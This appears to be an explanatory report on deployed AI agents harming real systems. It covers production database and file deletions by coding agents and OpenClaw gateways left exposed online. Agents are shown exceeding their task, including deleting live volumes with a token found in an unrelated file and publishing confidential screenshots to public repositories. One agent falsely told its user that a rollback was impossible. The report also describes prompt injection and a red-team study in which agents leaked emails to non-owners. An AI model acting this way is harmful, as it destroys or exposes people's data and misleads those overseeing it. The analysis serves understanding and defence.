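# When deployed AI systems do what nobody intended on real computer infrastructure

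## What is the gap between intended and actual behaviour?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and acts on the results. Companies and private users have given agents access to working files, mailboxes, databases and cloud accounts, and sometimes an agent does something nobody meant it to do. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases, including ones in which an agent deleted a company's live database, coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories, and an OpenAI agent entered Australian government health portals. The gap between intended and actual behaviour is the difference between what people wanted from an agent and what it did to the systems it could reach.

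The subject is narrower than AI error in general. A chatbot's bad advice can do damage only once a person follows it. Wang and colleagues count an event as an agent incident only if the agent itself used a tool to act, and the action either harmed someone or gave an attacker what the attacker wanted. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Their public catalogue separates cases in which the agent acted from cases in which a person acted on its output.

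### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into text. To make it an agent, developers add a harness, which is software that carries out the actions the model chooses, sometimes after a person approves them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and details about the machine, such as the folder the agent is working in. The model then writes either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command and return its output. If the model writes a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which uses the result to choose its next step. The loop continues until the model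 returns a message without a tool call.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the expense through the company's system, which flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Nobody has told the agent what the cap is, and no script determines what it does next. It might stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, or it might continue by guessing what the company wants.

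The model never touches a file or a database itself. It writes a request and the harness carries it out, so the harness is a natural place for a check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the damage that coding agents do to files, reports that most harnesses show the user an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. The harness also gives the model its information about the world, as text, and that text can leave out important facts. In one case from the study, an agent announced "No problems occurred" right after it had erased a file.

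Instructions can also get lost in long sessions. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of the session grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may omit an instruction. Wang and colleagues cite a personal assistant, running on the agent software OpenClaw, whose user had told it only to suggest deletions. The shortened record left out that instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails.

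Sources use the word "harness" slightly differently. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails that a model works under, and lists the tools and the environment separately. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it more broadly, for the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and affects things outside itself. The broader meaning is more useful for describing incidents, because the damage happens when software acts on the text a model produces.

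### What an agent can reach

A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* compares this to a wall with a door and a guard. The guard compares something the visitor has with something the guard knows, and opens the door if they match. The guard doesn't check what the visitor plans to do inside. The paper also compares the data behind one door to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. So an agent that only needs to read a database can also delete from it if its key permits both. An agent on a personal computer may not even need a credential of its own. Zhong and colleagues note that it runs with the user's privileges, so it can open or erase whatever the user can.

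How much harm a wrong step does depends on where it is run. Production is the live system that customers use. Software teams usually also keep a staging copy, where they try out changes before release, and test environments, where programmers can break things and start again. Deleting a table in staging does little harm, but the same command in production can erase customers' records. The command looks the same in both places, and the separation between them depends on how they are configured. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt an incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, they set up a project whose preview, test and production versions all shared one database. Running the tests, which is a normal way to check a repair, wiped 1,206 live records. The shared database is a hazard, meaning a feature of the environment that makes an ordinary step harmful.

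Least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles for designing protection, applies directly to AI agents. Under this rule, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their example, an airline lets its reservation staff make and cancel bookings but might bar them from printing the passenger list. They wrote that the rule mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, and that it also leaves fewer programs to inspect when somebody misuses a privilege.

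The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a reservation clerk, because someone has to know beforehand what the job needs, and an agent works out its steps as it goes. Zhong and colleagues point out that ordinary coding work reaches outside the project folder, for instance to read a user's settings or install a package.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Unless the sandbox has a flaw, the limit holds whatever the model chooses to do, which an instruction can't guarantee. But according to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools that the user adds have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, because the agent has to be able to change them to do any work.

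### Three meanings of "intended"

An agent's behaviour can be unintended in more than one way, because several parties have a say in what it does. The user asks for something. The builder, who sets up the agent, configures what it may do and when it must stop. The owner of the system the agent acts on permits some uses and forbids others. Often one company fills all three roles, which makes the differences between them hard to see.

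The user's request is usually the vaguest of these. Some departures from it are clear failures. Zhong and colleagues found agents that deleted files the user had asked them to archive, and one that deleted all of a project's code when the user had asked it to delete only the files it had created. Departures are harder to judge when the request has unspoken limits, as with the hotel cap.

A builder's configuration is more exact. Anthropic's examples are rules to flag any expense over $100 and never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. But such rules cover only the situations the builder foresaw. The model also may not follow a rule written in its prompt, whereas a rule in the harness's code can block the action.

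Saltzer and Schroeder called a use of information unauthorized when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls that information, and possibly even against the constraints the system is supposed to enforce. Under this definition, an agent can act against the system owner's wishes without encountering any of those constraints.

Suppose a receptionist at a dental clinic asks an agent whether a supplier has shipped last week's order of gloves. The clinic's technician has configured the agent to use any sign-in saved in the browser and to ask before spending money. One saved sign-in belongs to a colleague who used to work for the supplier, and it still opens the supplier's staff system. The agent signs in, looks up the order and reports that the gloves left on Tuesday. The receptionist got a correct answer and the agent followed the technician's rules, but the supplier never agreed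 to let customers into its staff system. If the agent had instead bought more gloves from the supplier's public shop without asking, it would have broken the technician's rule, but the supplier would have had no complaint.

A US lawsuit involved this kind of split. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon's website for a user. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not permit this, then sued in November 2025 under a federal law against computer intrusion and its Californian counterpart. The trial court saw strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and issued a preliminary injunction. A federal appeals court lifted the injunction on August 4, 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Circuit Judge Milan Smith (2026) held that, on the facts presented,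 it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected a further bid by Amazon on September 10.

Amazon's refusal still stood after the ruling. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, limited the holding to the meaning of "access" in the two statutes, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds. Whether an agent's action broke a particular law is a separate question from whether the system's owner allowed it.

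Different parties permit different actions, so no list of forbidden actions can work for everyone. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an agent forwarding an email to an outside address, which is routine for a company that lists the address as a trusted contact but a leak for another company. A filter that checks only the action will therefore miss some harm, because it lacks information about whose data is involved and whom and what the company has approved. The paper considers only harm to the organisation that deployed the agent. By that measure the clinic's agent did nothing wrong, so the measure is too narrow for cases where an agent serves its deployer at someone else's expense.

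### Attackers, accidents and demonstrations

An attacker can often misuse an agent without breaking into anything. Prompt injection is text planted in material that an agent reads, which the agent treats as an instruction. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching a user's inbox reads an email containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model might comply. The loop makes this possible because it puts the email's text in the same prompt as the user's request. Codex attaches a role to each message in the prompt, which Bolin explains indicates how much weight the content should have, but the model has to apply that weighting itself. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections and monitors for them in use, but concedes that these safeguards together don't guarantee protection.

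In 62 of the 72 harmful real-world incidents that Wang and colleagues examined, there was no attacker. The agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard. A defence that searches for planted instructions would not catch these cases.

A separate distinction is between realised harm, which a real party suffered, and demonstrated harm, which researchers showed to be possible. Kumar and colleagues contrast the Replit deletion, which destroyed real data, with a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Copilot send out data without the user clicking on anything malicious. The flaw was in a shipped product, but nobody documented harm to a customer, so Kumar and colleagues record it as demonstrated.

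Kumar and colleagues record each event's outcome separately from how it came to light, so they don't assume that accidents and criminal attacks do harm while research does none. An attacker's attempt can fail, an accident can be a near miss, and a researcher's controlled test on a live system can hurt an outsider. Demonstrations are good evidence of what an agent could do, but not of how often it happens.

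### When a mistake becomes harm

One of the reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" (a tilde). On many computers, an unquoted tilde in a command stands for the user's home directory, the folder that holds all of their own files. The agent left the tilde unquoted, so its command deleted that directory. This would not have happened if the agent had lacked permission to delete the directory, or if the harness or a person had blocked the command. A recent backup would have allowed most of the lost files to be restored.

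In deletions, leaks and intrusions, with or without an attacker, a mistaken step does harm only if the agent has the authority to take it and nothing stops or reverses it. Authority here means whatever the systems actually let the agent do, whether or not anyone meant to allow it, so it includes access the agent gained by getting past a safeguard. Some steps can't be reversed. A deleted table may be restored from a backup, but the owner of a leaked password can only replace it and check whether anyone used it in the meantime.

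## How did agents come to delete live data?

Between July 2025 and September 2026, four coding agents deleted live data in incidents that the owners or their hosting companies later described in detail. No attacker was involved. Two of the agents had no reason to delete anything, and the other two were deleting copies when they deleted the originals too.

The owners' accounts are good evidence of what the agent ran and what disappeared. They are much weaker evidence of why the model chose a particular step, because that part often comes from asking the agent. The agent answers by writing a new explanation from the record of the session, and this explanation can match the record in every detail without identifying what produced the action.

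### Replit and the SaaStr database, July 2025

Replit is an online service where a person describes a program and an agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin was testing it by building an app for SaaStr, a community he founded for people in the software business. Nine days and more than 100 hours into the work, the agent deleted the app's production database. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

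The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reports that the freeze covered actions as well as code. The agent had been instructed to follow the freeze, but it must still have had write access to the database, because the deletion succeeded.

The agent's aim at that moment is uncertain. Its explanation, which PC Gamer put in a headline, was "I panicked instead of thinking". A person might well write that after an accident, so a model trained on human writing can produce the sentence whether or not anything like panic took place.

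Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful account on July 20, writing that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". So the agent was working on the version of the app that was still being built, but it was connected to the live database. A practice copy of the database would have been enough for that work. A test run could have caused the deletion, as in Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, but their experiment can't show that this is what happened with Lemkin's agent.

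The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data was gone and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes. According to Vanlightly in *Remediation*, Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back. A rollback discards everything that happened after the chosen checkpoint, which can include good work.

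SaaStr wrote that the agent tried to conceal the deletion and that it "lied" (the quotation marks are SaaStr's). There is good evidence that the agent made a false statement, but not that it intended to deceive. A model can be wrong about the platform it runs on and still write just as fluently. Whatever its cause, the statement was dangerous because, if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up on data that he could still restore.

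Masad said that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and that users could now restore a database with one click. Neither change relies on the agent obeying a freeze.

### Claude Code and DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community of people learning to work with data. On the night of February 26, 2026, an agent he was working with destroyed the community's course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Writing as alexeyondata, Grigorev published a frank post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

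Grigorev wanted to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, together with Terraform, a program that builds and removes servers, networks and databases according to a written description. Terraform lists what it has built in a state file, and its destroy command removes what the file lists. Without that file, Terraform has no record that anything exists.

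Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep the two apart, but he overruled it. From then on, any change to the new site also involved the course platform's infrastructure.

Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform, the program found no list of existing resources and started to build everything from scratch. Grigorev noticed that it was creating far too many resources and stopped it, but it had already made some duplicates. He told the agent to identify the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those.

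While the agent worked on this, Grigorev fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the older one. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then reported that it could not finish the job with Amazon's tool and would use Terraform's destroy command, which would be "cleaner and simpler". That command would have removed the duplicates if the newer state file had still been in place, but it instead removed the course platform, including its database, private network and servers.

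Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which explains the duplicates but only part of the deletion. While the state file was missing, Terraform had no record of the live platform and so could not have destroyed it. Grigorev tried to repair the mistake by restoring the correct file in the middle of a cleanup, and this made it possible for the agent to delete the platform.

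Grigorev was watching this time and saw that the agent meant to run the destroy command. He let it continue because it seemed logical that the program that had built the duplicates should also remove them. He would have stopped it if he had known that the list had changed. In his timeline, he also describes the command as "auto-approve", an option that skips Terraform's request for confirmation.

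The cleanup required permission to delete only a few recently created resources, but the agent had permission to delete everything that Terraform managed in production. It could also change the file that determined which resources Terraform managed.

The backups disappeared too. AWS made an automatic snapshot, a copy of the whole database, every night at 2 a.m., and the request to delete the database also covered the snapshots. Grigorev could see a log entry for the latest one but couldn't open the snapshot itself. Around midnight he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Support staff then found a snapshot on Amazon's side that he couldn't see on his own screen.

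AWS restored that snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. One table of course answers held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev says everything was restored. He doesn't mention any missing student work, although a nightly copy would normally lack anything submitted after 2 a.m.

Grigorev wrote that he was at fault for leaving Terraform to the agent and relying on backups he had never fully tested. He now reads each plan and runs the commands himself. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argued that limiting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. His own case supports this, because the destroy command was a reasonable way to remove duplicates, and a filter that blocked it would also have blocked its correct use.

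### Cursor and PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while the data was still missing. The post drew millions of views. The hosting company, Railway, responded with a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the main sequence of events but differ on several details. News reports mixed details from both.

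The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. This required an API token, a key that lets a program send requests to a service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. A single request then deleted the production volume in nine seconds, according to Crane.

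Several things might have stopped it. Crane's project rules prohibited the agent from guessing. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems. Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their services, stayed recoverable for 48 hours. But the agent sent its request directly to Railway's API, which had no such recovery period. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, as it would have for a company's automatic deployment script.

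Railway's staff already knew about this difference between the dashboard and the API. On April 13, eleven days before the agent deleted Crane's volume, a customer asked on the company's support forum whether anyone could recover a lost volume. An employee replied in that thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

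#### The date

The deletion took place on Friday, April 24, 2026. Crane wrote in his post on Saturday, April 25, that the agent had deleted the database "yesterday afternoon". He also placed an April 23 announcement by Railway on the day before the incident. Some reports confuse the date. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) for ABC News calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which is correct only if one counts from Crane's post.

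#### The key

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to his services. He wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing had warned him of this. Abdelwahab wrote that the token was "account scoped", meaning that it gave access to everything in the account, and that Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a note on product changes, describes the same token as long-lived and account-scoped.

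Each side is partly right about whether a safer token was available. Railway did have tokens that worked only in one workspace, project or environment, and one that worked only in staging could not have deleted the production volume. But Crane wanted tokens limited by what they could do, so that one for managing domains could manage only domains. Abdelwahab's list contains none of that kind. He also conceded that the process for creating tokens made the broadest one the easiest choice.

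#### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented the reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

Other evidence supports parts of the reply. Crane later showed the file containing the rules on camera for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, and Abdelwahab confirms that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. But the reply is the only evidence that the model mistook the production volume for a staging one, and it may be wrong. ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane whether the reply came from the original session or from a new one that he had asked to interpret the events, and recommended relying on session logs instead. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a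 commercial reason to blame missing controls, but its advice to rely on logs is still sound.

The reply is unreliable even about the rules. One rule it quotes forbids destructive "git commands", which act on the stored history of a project's code. A request to delete a storage volume is not a git command, but the agent applied the rule to the deletion anyway and reported a violation. The rule's author may well have wanted it to cover such a deletion, but that doesn't show that the model considered the rule before it acted.

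#### The data

Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume appeared to delete them too. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Reports that PocketOS lost three months of data are accurate for that weekend.

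They are inaccurate about the final outcome. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes a follow-up post in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The article dates the post to April 27, while Leib dates it to Sunday, April 26, a difference time zones could explain. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard, and Railway also kept separate disaster copies at another site. He wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". Crane has publicly confirmed the recovery, but the claim that all the data was recovered comes from Railway.

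Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes, counting from when the two of them got in touch. Crane had posted a public message to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS therefore spent most of a weekend without its recent data even though a usable copy existed.

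The recovery is also hard to reconcile with what Railway's employee had told the other customer on April 13. Perhaps "permanent" meant only that the ordinary product had no way to undo the deletion. It is unclear whether a customer without a widely read post would have received a copy from the disaster backups. Railway has since removed some of the uncertainty by giving API deletions the same 48-hour delay as dashboard deletions.

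### Claude Code and the 48,000 files, September 2026

The fourth deletion happened on a developer's own Windows computer, with no hosting company involved. The developer described it in a Reddit post and later took the post down, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (September 25, 2026). The most detailed summary is Antipov's Russian-language article, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026). The press coverage all goes back to that one post, so agreement between reports adds little evidence. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, though the reported mechanism is specific enough to follow.

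Claude Code was repairing software that analyses historical prices of stock options, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. It had finished most of its jobs but still had to rebuild a testing environment, which meant refreshing a mirror, or second copy, of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

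The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. To remove such a copy safely, a script has to delete each junction without opening it. The agent's script instead left the junctions in place, went through them as if they were folders, and deleted the files they led to, which belonged to the live project.

The script logged 55,550 deleted files. The agent had meant to remove the old mirror, which accounted for 7,332 of them. The developer counts the other 48,218 as live files. The deletion took 103 seconds, or more than 460 live files a second, so a person watching the screen would have had little chance to limit the damage.

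The agent needed permission to delete files in only one folder, but its script could also delete files in the live project. Claude Code has a sandbox, but Antipov notes that on Windows it works only with WSL2, an added layer that runs Linux. Even with WSL2, the sandbox might not have helped, because the agent had been repairing the live project and presumably needed to change files there.

The script also reached the folder where Git, a program that records every version of a project, stored the project's history. SC Media UK describes the history as unrecoverable. Developers usually keep another copy on a remote server, but this developer admitted to not having an up-to-date one. In the three earlier cases, the owners got their data back because a hosting company held a copy that the owner couldn't see or that the agent had called unusable, but nobody held such a copy in this case.

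Abdelwahab had written in April that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. This agent instead told the developer to stop and read, and said that it had broken something. That was more helpful than the false advice Lemkin received in 2025, but the warning came after the script had finished, and the developer had much less left to restore from.

| Case | What the owner meant | What happened | Access wider than the task needed | Was the data recovered? |
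|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Build an app, with all changes on hold during a freeze | The agent deleted the live database | An agent working in development could write to the production database | Yes, by a rollback that the agent had called impossible |
| Claude Code and DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Move another website to AWS and delete only the accidental duplicates | The agent restored an old state file and destroyed the course platform | It could delete everything that Terraform managed in production | Yes, after about 24 hours, from a snapshot that AWS found |
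| Cursor and PocketOS, April 2026 | Complete a routine task in staging | The agent found a token and deleted the production volume, which also made the backups unavailable | The token, made for managing domains, opened the whole Railway account | Yes, after about two days; Railway says all of it |
| Claude Code and the 48,000 files, September 2026 | Refresh a second copy of a project | The agent's cleanup script followed links into the live project | The script could delete files outside the old copy | No recovery reported; the developer had no current remote copy |

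## How do deployed AI systems leak data and credentials?

A leak is usually harder to notice than a deletion because nothing stops working, and the owner may first hear of it from a stranger. Deployed agents have leaked data in three main ways. Some users left an agent's controls reachable from the internet. Some agents published private material, or gave it to the wrong person, during ordinary work. Outsiders have also planted text or code that made an agent hand over data.

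### Exposed by setup

OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that people run on their own computer or a rented server. Users message it through WhatsApp, Slack or a similar app, and it acts through the accounts they have connected, such as email or a calendar. Its name changed twice in the last week of January 2026, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw. The number of copies visible from the internet rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in less than a week, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild* by Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines.

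People exposed the gateway, the program that connects the chat apps, the model and the tools. It also serves a web page, the control panel, where the owner can talk to the agent and change its settings. One setting controls whether the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on ("loopback") or listens on every network the machine belongs to. Listening on every network usually lets the household's other devices connect to a laptop at home, but it can let anyone on the internet connect to a rented server with a public address.

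Some press coverage, including SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), blamed the default, reporting that OpenClaw listened on all networks out of the box. But OpenClaw's own documentation page, *Network exposure*, lists loopback as the default on regular machines. That page is from later in 2026 and may not describe the January version, but Censys described the same local default at the time.

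The answer is less clear for people who ran OpenClaw in a container, a package that gives a program its own small private network. By March 2026, OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat* had added a warning to the project's container file. The container used loopback "for security", but in a common setup this made the gateway unreachable even from the computer hosting the container. According to the warning, users could fix this by sharing the host's network, or by listening on all networks and setting a login. A user could therefore have set the gateway to listen on all networks by following the project's own instructions.

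Two versions of OpenClaw's configuration page give different defaults for containers. In one, the gateway listens only on loopback, while in the other it listens on all networks unless the user chooses another setting, though it refuses to start that way without a login. The first version matches the March warning and is presumably older.

So the default explains little of the exposure in January, at least outside containers. Users mostly opened the gateway themselves, as Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security company Bitsight, describes. The setup process asked them which connections to accept. They wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so many rented a cheap server and chose the wide setting. OpenClaw then blocked the control panel on unencrypted connections, but its error message named the option that would lift the block. Other users put a second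 program in front of the gateway, which made every visitor look local and could leave the panel with no login at all. (Why people accept this sort of risk is a separate question.)

#### Reachable and open

Censys found that most of the instances it saw on the internet still required a token for access. A token may have given little protection, though, because OpenClaw accepted one that Cruz set to the single letter "a". Versions under earlier names, such as Moltbot, could also run with no login. The first release called OpenClaw removed that option, but Cruz saw the number of Moltbot instances keep growing afterwards. OpenClaw now rejects blank tokens, and its security check warns about any shorter than 24 characters.

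A strong token may not help if the software has a flaw. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flagged 35.4% of the instances it observed as vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on the machine. Many owners were running old versions even though patches existed. The scan detected apparent weaknesses and doesn't show how many machines attackers broke into.

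Anyone who did get in would inherit the agent's access, which SiliconANGLE lists as including keys for other services, browser sessions and connected messaging accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that some users' control panels were already leaking keys to other companies' services, and Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, quotes Cisco researchers saying something similar. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) puts the number of leaking instances at more than 1,800, but the text is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it's weak support for an exact number.

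Attackers were looking for exposed systems. Cruz quotes researchers who put a decoy gateway online and saw the first probes within minutes. SecurityScorecard matched 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, though a match doesn't show that the intruder came in through OpenClaw. All this is good reason to think keys leaked, but it gives little idea of how many owners lost anything as a result.

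#### Why the counts differ

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw instances range from 21,639 to more than 135,000. They differ partly because people were installing OpenClaw very fast and partly because the companies counted different things.

On January 31, a day after the first OpenClaw release, Censys searched for control panels with one of the two older names in the page title. It would have missed any panel that already showed the new name. Bitsight scanned every day, but only on OpenClaw's default port, the numbered channel on which the gateway normally listens. Its total included every distinct instance it had seen over 13 days, even those that had since gone offline.

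SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed OpenClaw instances on 28,663 internet addresses, so counting instances rather than addresses raises its total by 40%. The largest count comes from a February news story, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, which gives SecurityScorecard's total "as of this writing". That figure probably came from the company's public dashboard, which refreshed every 15 minutes. In its own post, SecurityScorecard mentions only the first 40,000 and continued growth, and doesn't explain whether the running total excluded instances that had gone offline. If it included them, the total would exceed the number online at any one time.

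Censys's OpenClaw count was 63,070 by March 31. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) calls this a sharp fall from the February peak. But it is about three times Censys's January figure, so part of the apparent fall may come from comparing counts that two companies made with different methods.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What it counted |
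|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Control panels with either of the older names in the page title |
| January 27 to February 8 | Cruz | More than 30,000 | Distinct instances seen on any day, default port only |
| February 9 (date of report) | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | Instances, on 28,663 addresses |
| February | SecurityScorecard, in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* | Over 135,000 | A running total |
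| March 31 | Censys, in CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Instances that responded that day |

These numbers support the claim that tens of thousands of people put the control panel of a powerful agent where anyone could find it. They don't show how many of those agents a stranger could command, and most of the panels that Censys saw had some kind of access control.

### Published by the agent

In September 2026 the security company Glow reported that coding agents had leaked screenshots by posting them publicly online. Glow's *PixelLeak* traces the leak to a missing feature in GitHub, the site where many companies store their code. Developers often ask an agent to fix a user interface and attach before-and-after screenshots so that colleagues can review the change. People can upload images through GitHub's website, but the agents were working from the command line, which had no image upload. Some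 of them created a public repository, a project folder that anyone can open, and put the screenshots there for the reviewers.

Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent had verified a fix to a billing screen and published screenshots showing a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

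The companies were unlikely to notice the leaks. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. A security team that checks only the company's GitHub account won't find those repositories. Glow adds that automatic scanners for leaked secrets read text, so they miss a password or a customer's name in an image.

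At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began to publish review screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a reusable set of instructions, and they applied it to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, and written summaries of features that the company would not release for weeks or months.

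Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, running Opus 5, on a version of Minesweeper. The task was to change the colour of a header and show the result. The agent wrote that reviewers had to see the images and that the private repository could contain only the game's single file. Hosting the images elsewhere met both requirements, it wrote, "so I created a new public repo". This explanation fits what it did, but the agent did not list keeping the images private as a requirement. A person who knew that the work was confidential would have seen the problem immediately.

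Agents may not have chosen to publish all 13,000 images. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow found that agents at several large organisations had started using the tool on their own, but developers can also run it themselves. Glow also has a commercial interest in reporting these leaks, which began on employees' computers, because it sells security software for those machines. Still, anyone could download the images, regardless of who chose to publish them.

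On March 28, 2026, the security company CybelAngel found a smaller leak, a public repository holding 880 files of notes that belonged to a consultant at a French technology firm. CybelAngel attributes the publication to an AI tool in *How an AI Tool Pushed Client Strategy Notes to GitHub*. The files concerned dozens of CybelAngel's own clients and stayed public for about 48 hours.

Data can leak within a company by reaching too many people. Zhang and Jiang cite an agent at Meta that posted to an internal forum without authorisation in March 2026 and exposed operational data for two hours. Whether a post is a leak depends on who can read it, and the forum's name may be the only information an agent has about that.

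### Told to the wrong person

An agent that takes messages from several people has to work out whose requests to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this with six OpenClaw agents that ran for two weeks in a live laboratory. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), email, long-term memory and unrestricted command-line access. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who controlled its setup, but other people could also message it by email or on the chat service Discord.

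Twenty AI researchers were encouraged to break the agents in any way they could think of. The study reports eleven cases in detail. It wasn't designed to estimate how often agents fail, since one successful attempt was enough to show that a failure could happen.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash claimed there was an urgent problem and asked Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash returned a file of 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher asked for the contents, Ash supplied the full text of nine unrelated emails.

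Another agent, Jarvis, managed a fictional owner's mailbox, in which the team had planted a bank account number and a US Social Security number. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when the same person asked for whole emails, it sent them with both numbers included. The refusal evidently depended on how the request was worded. Similarly, the agent Doug refused to arrange a meeting between a stranger and its owner, but revealed the owner's private email address.

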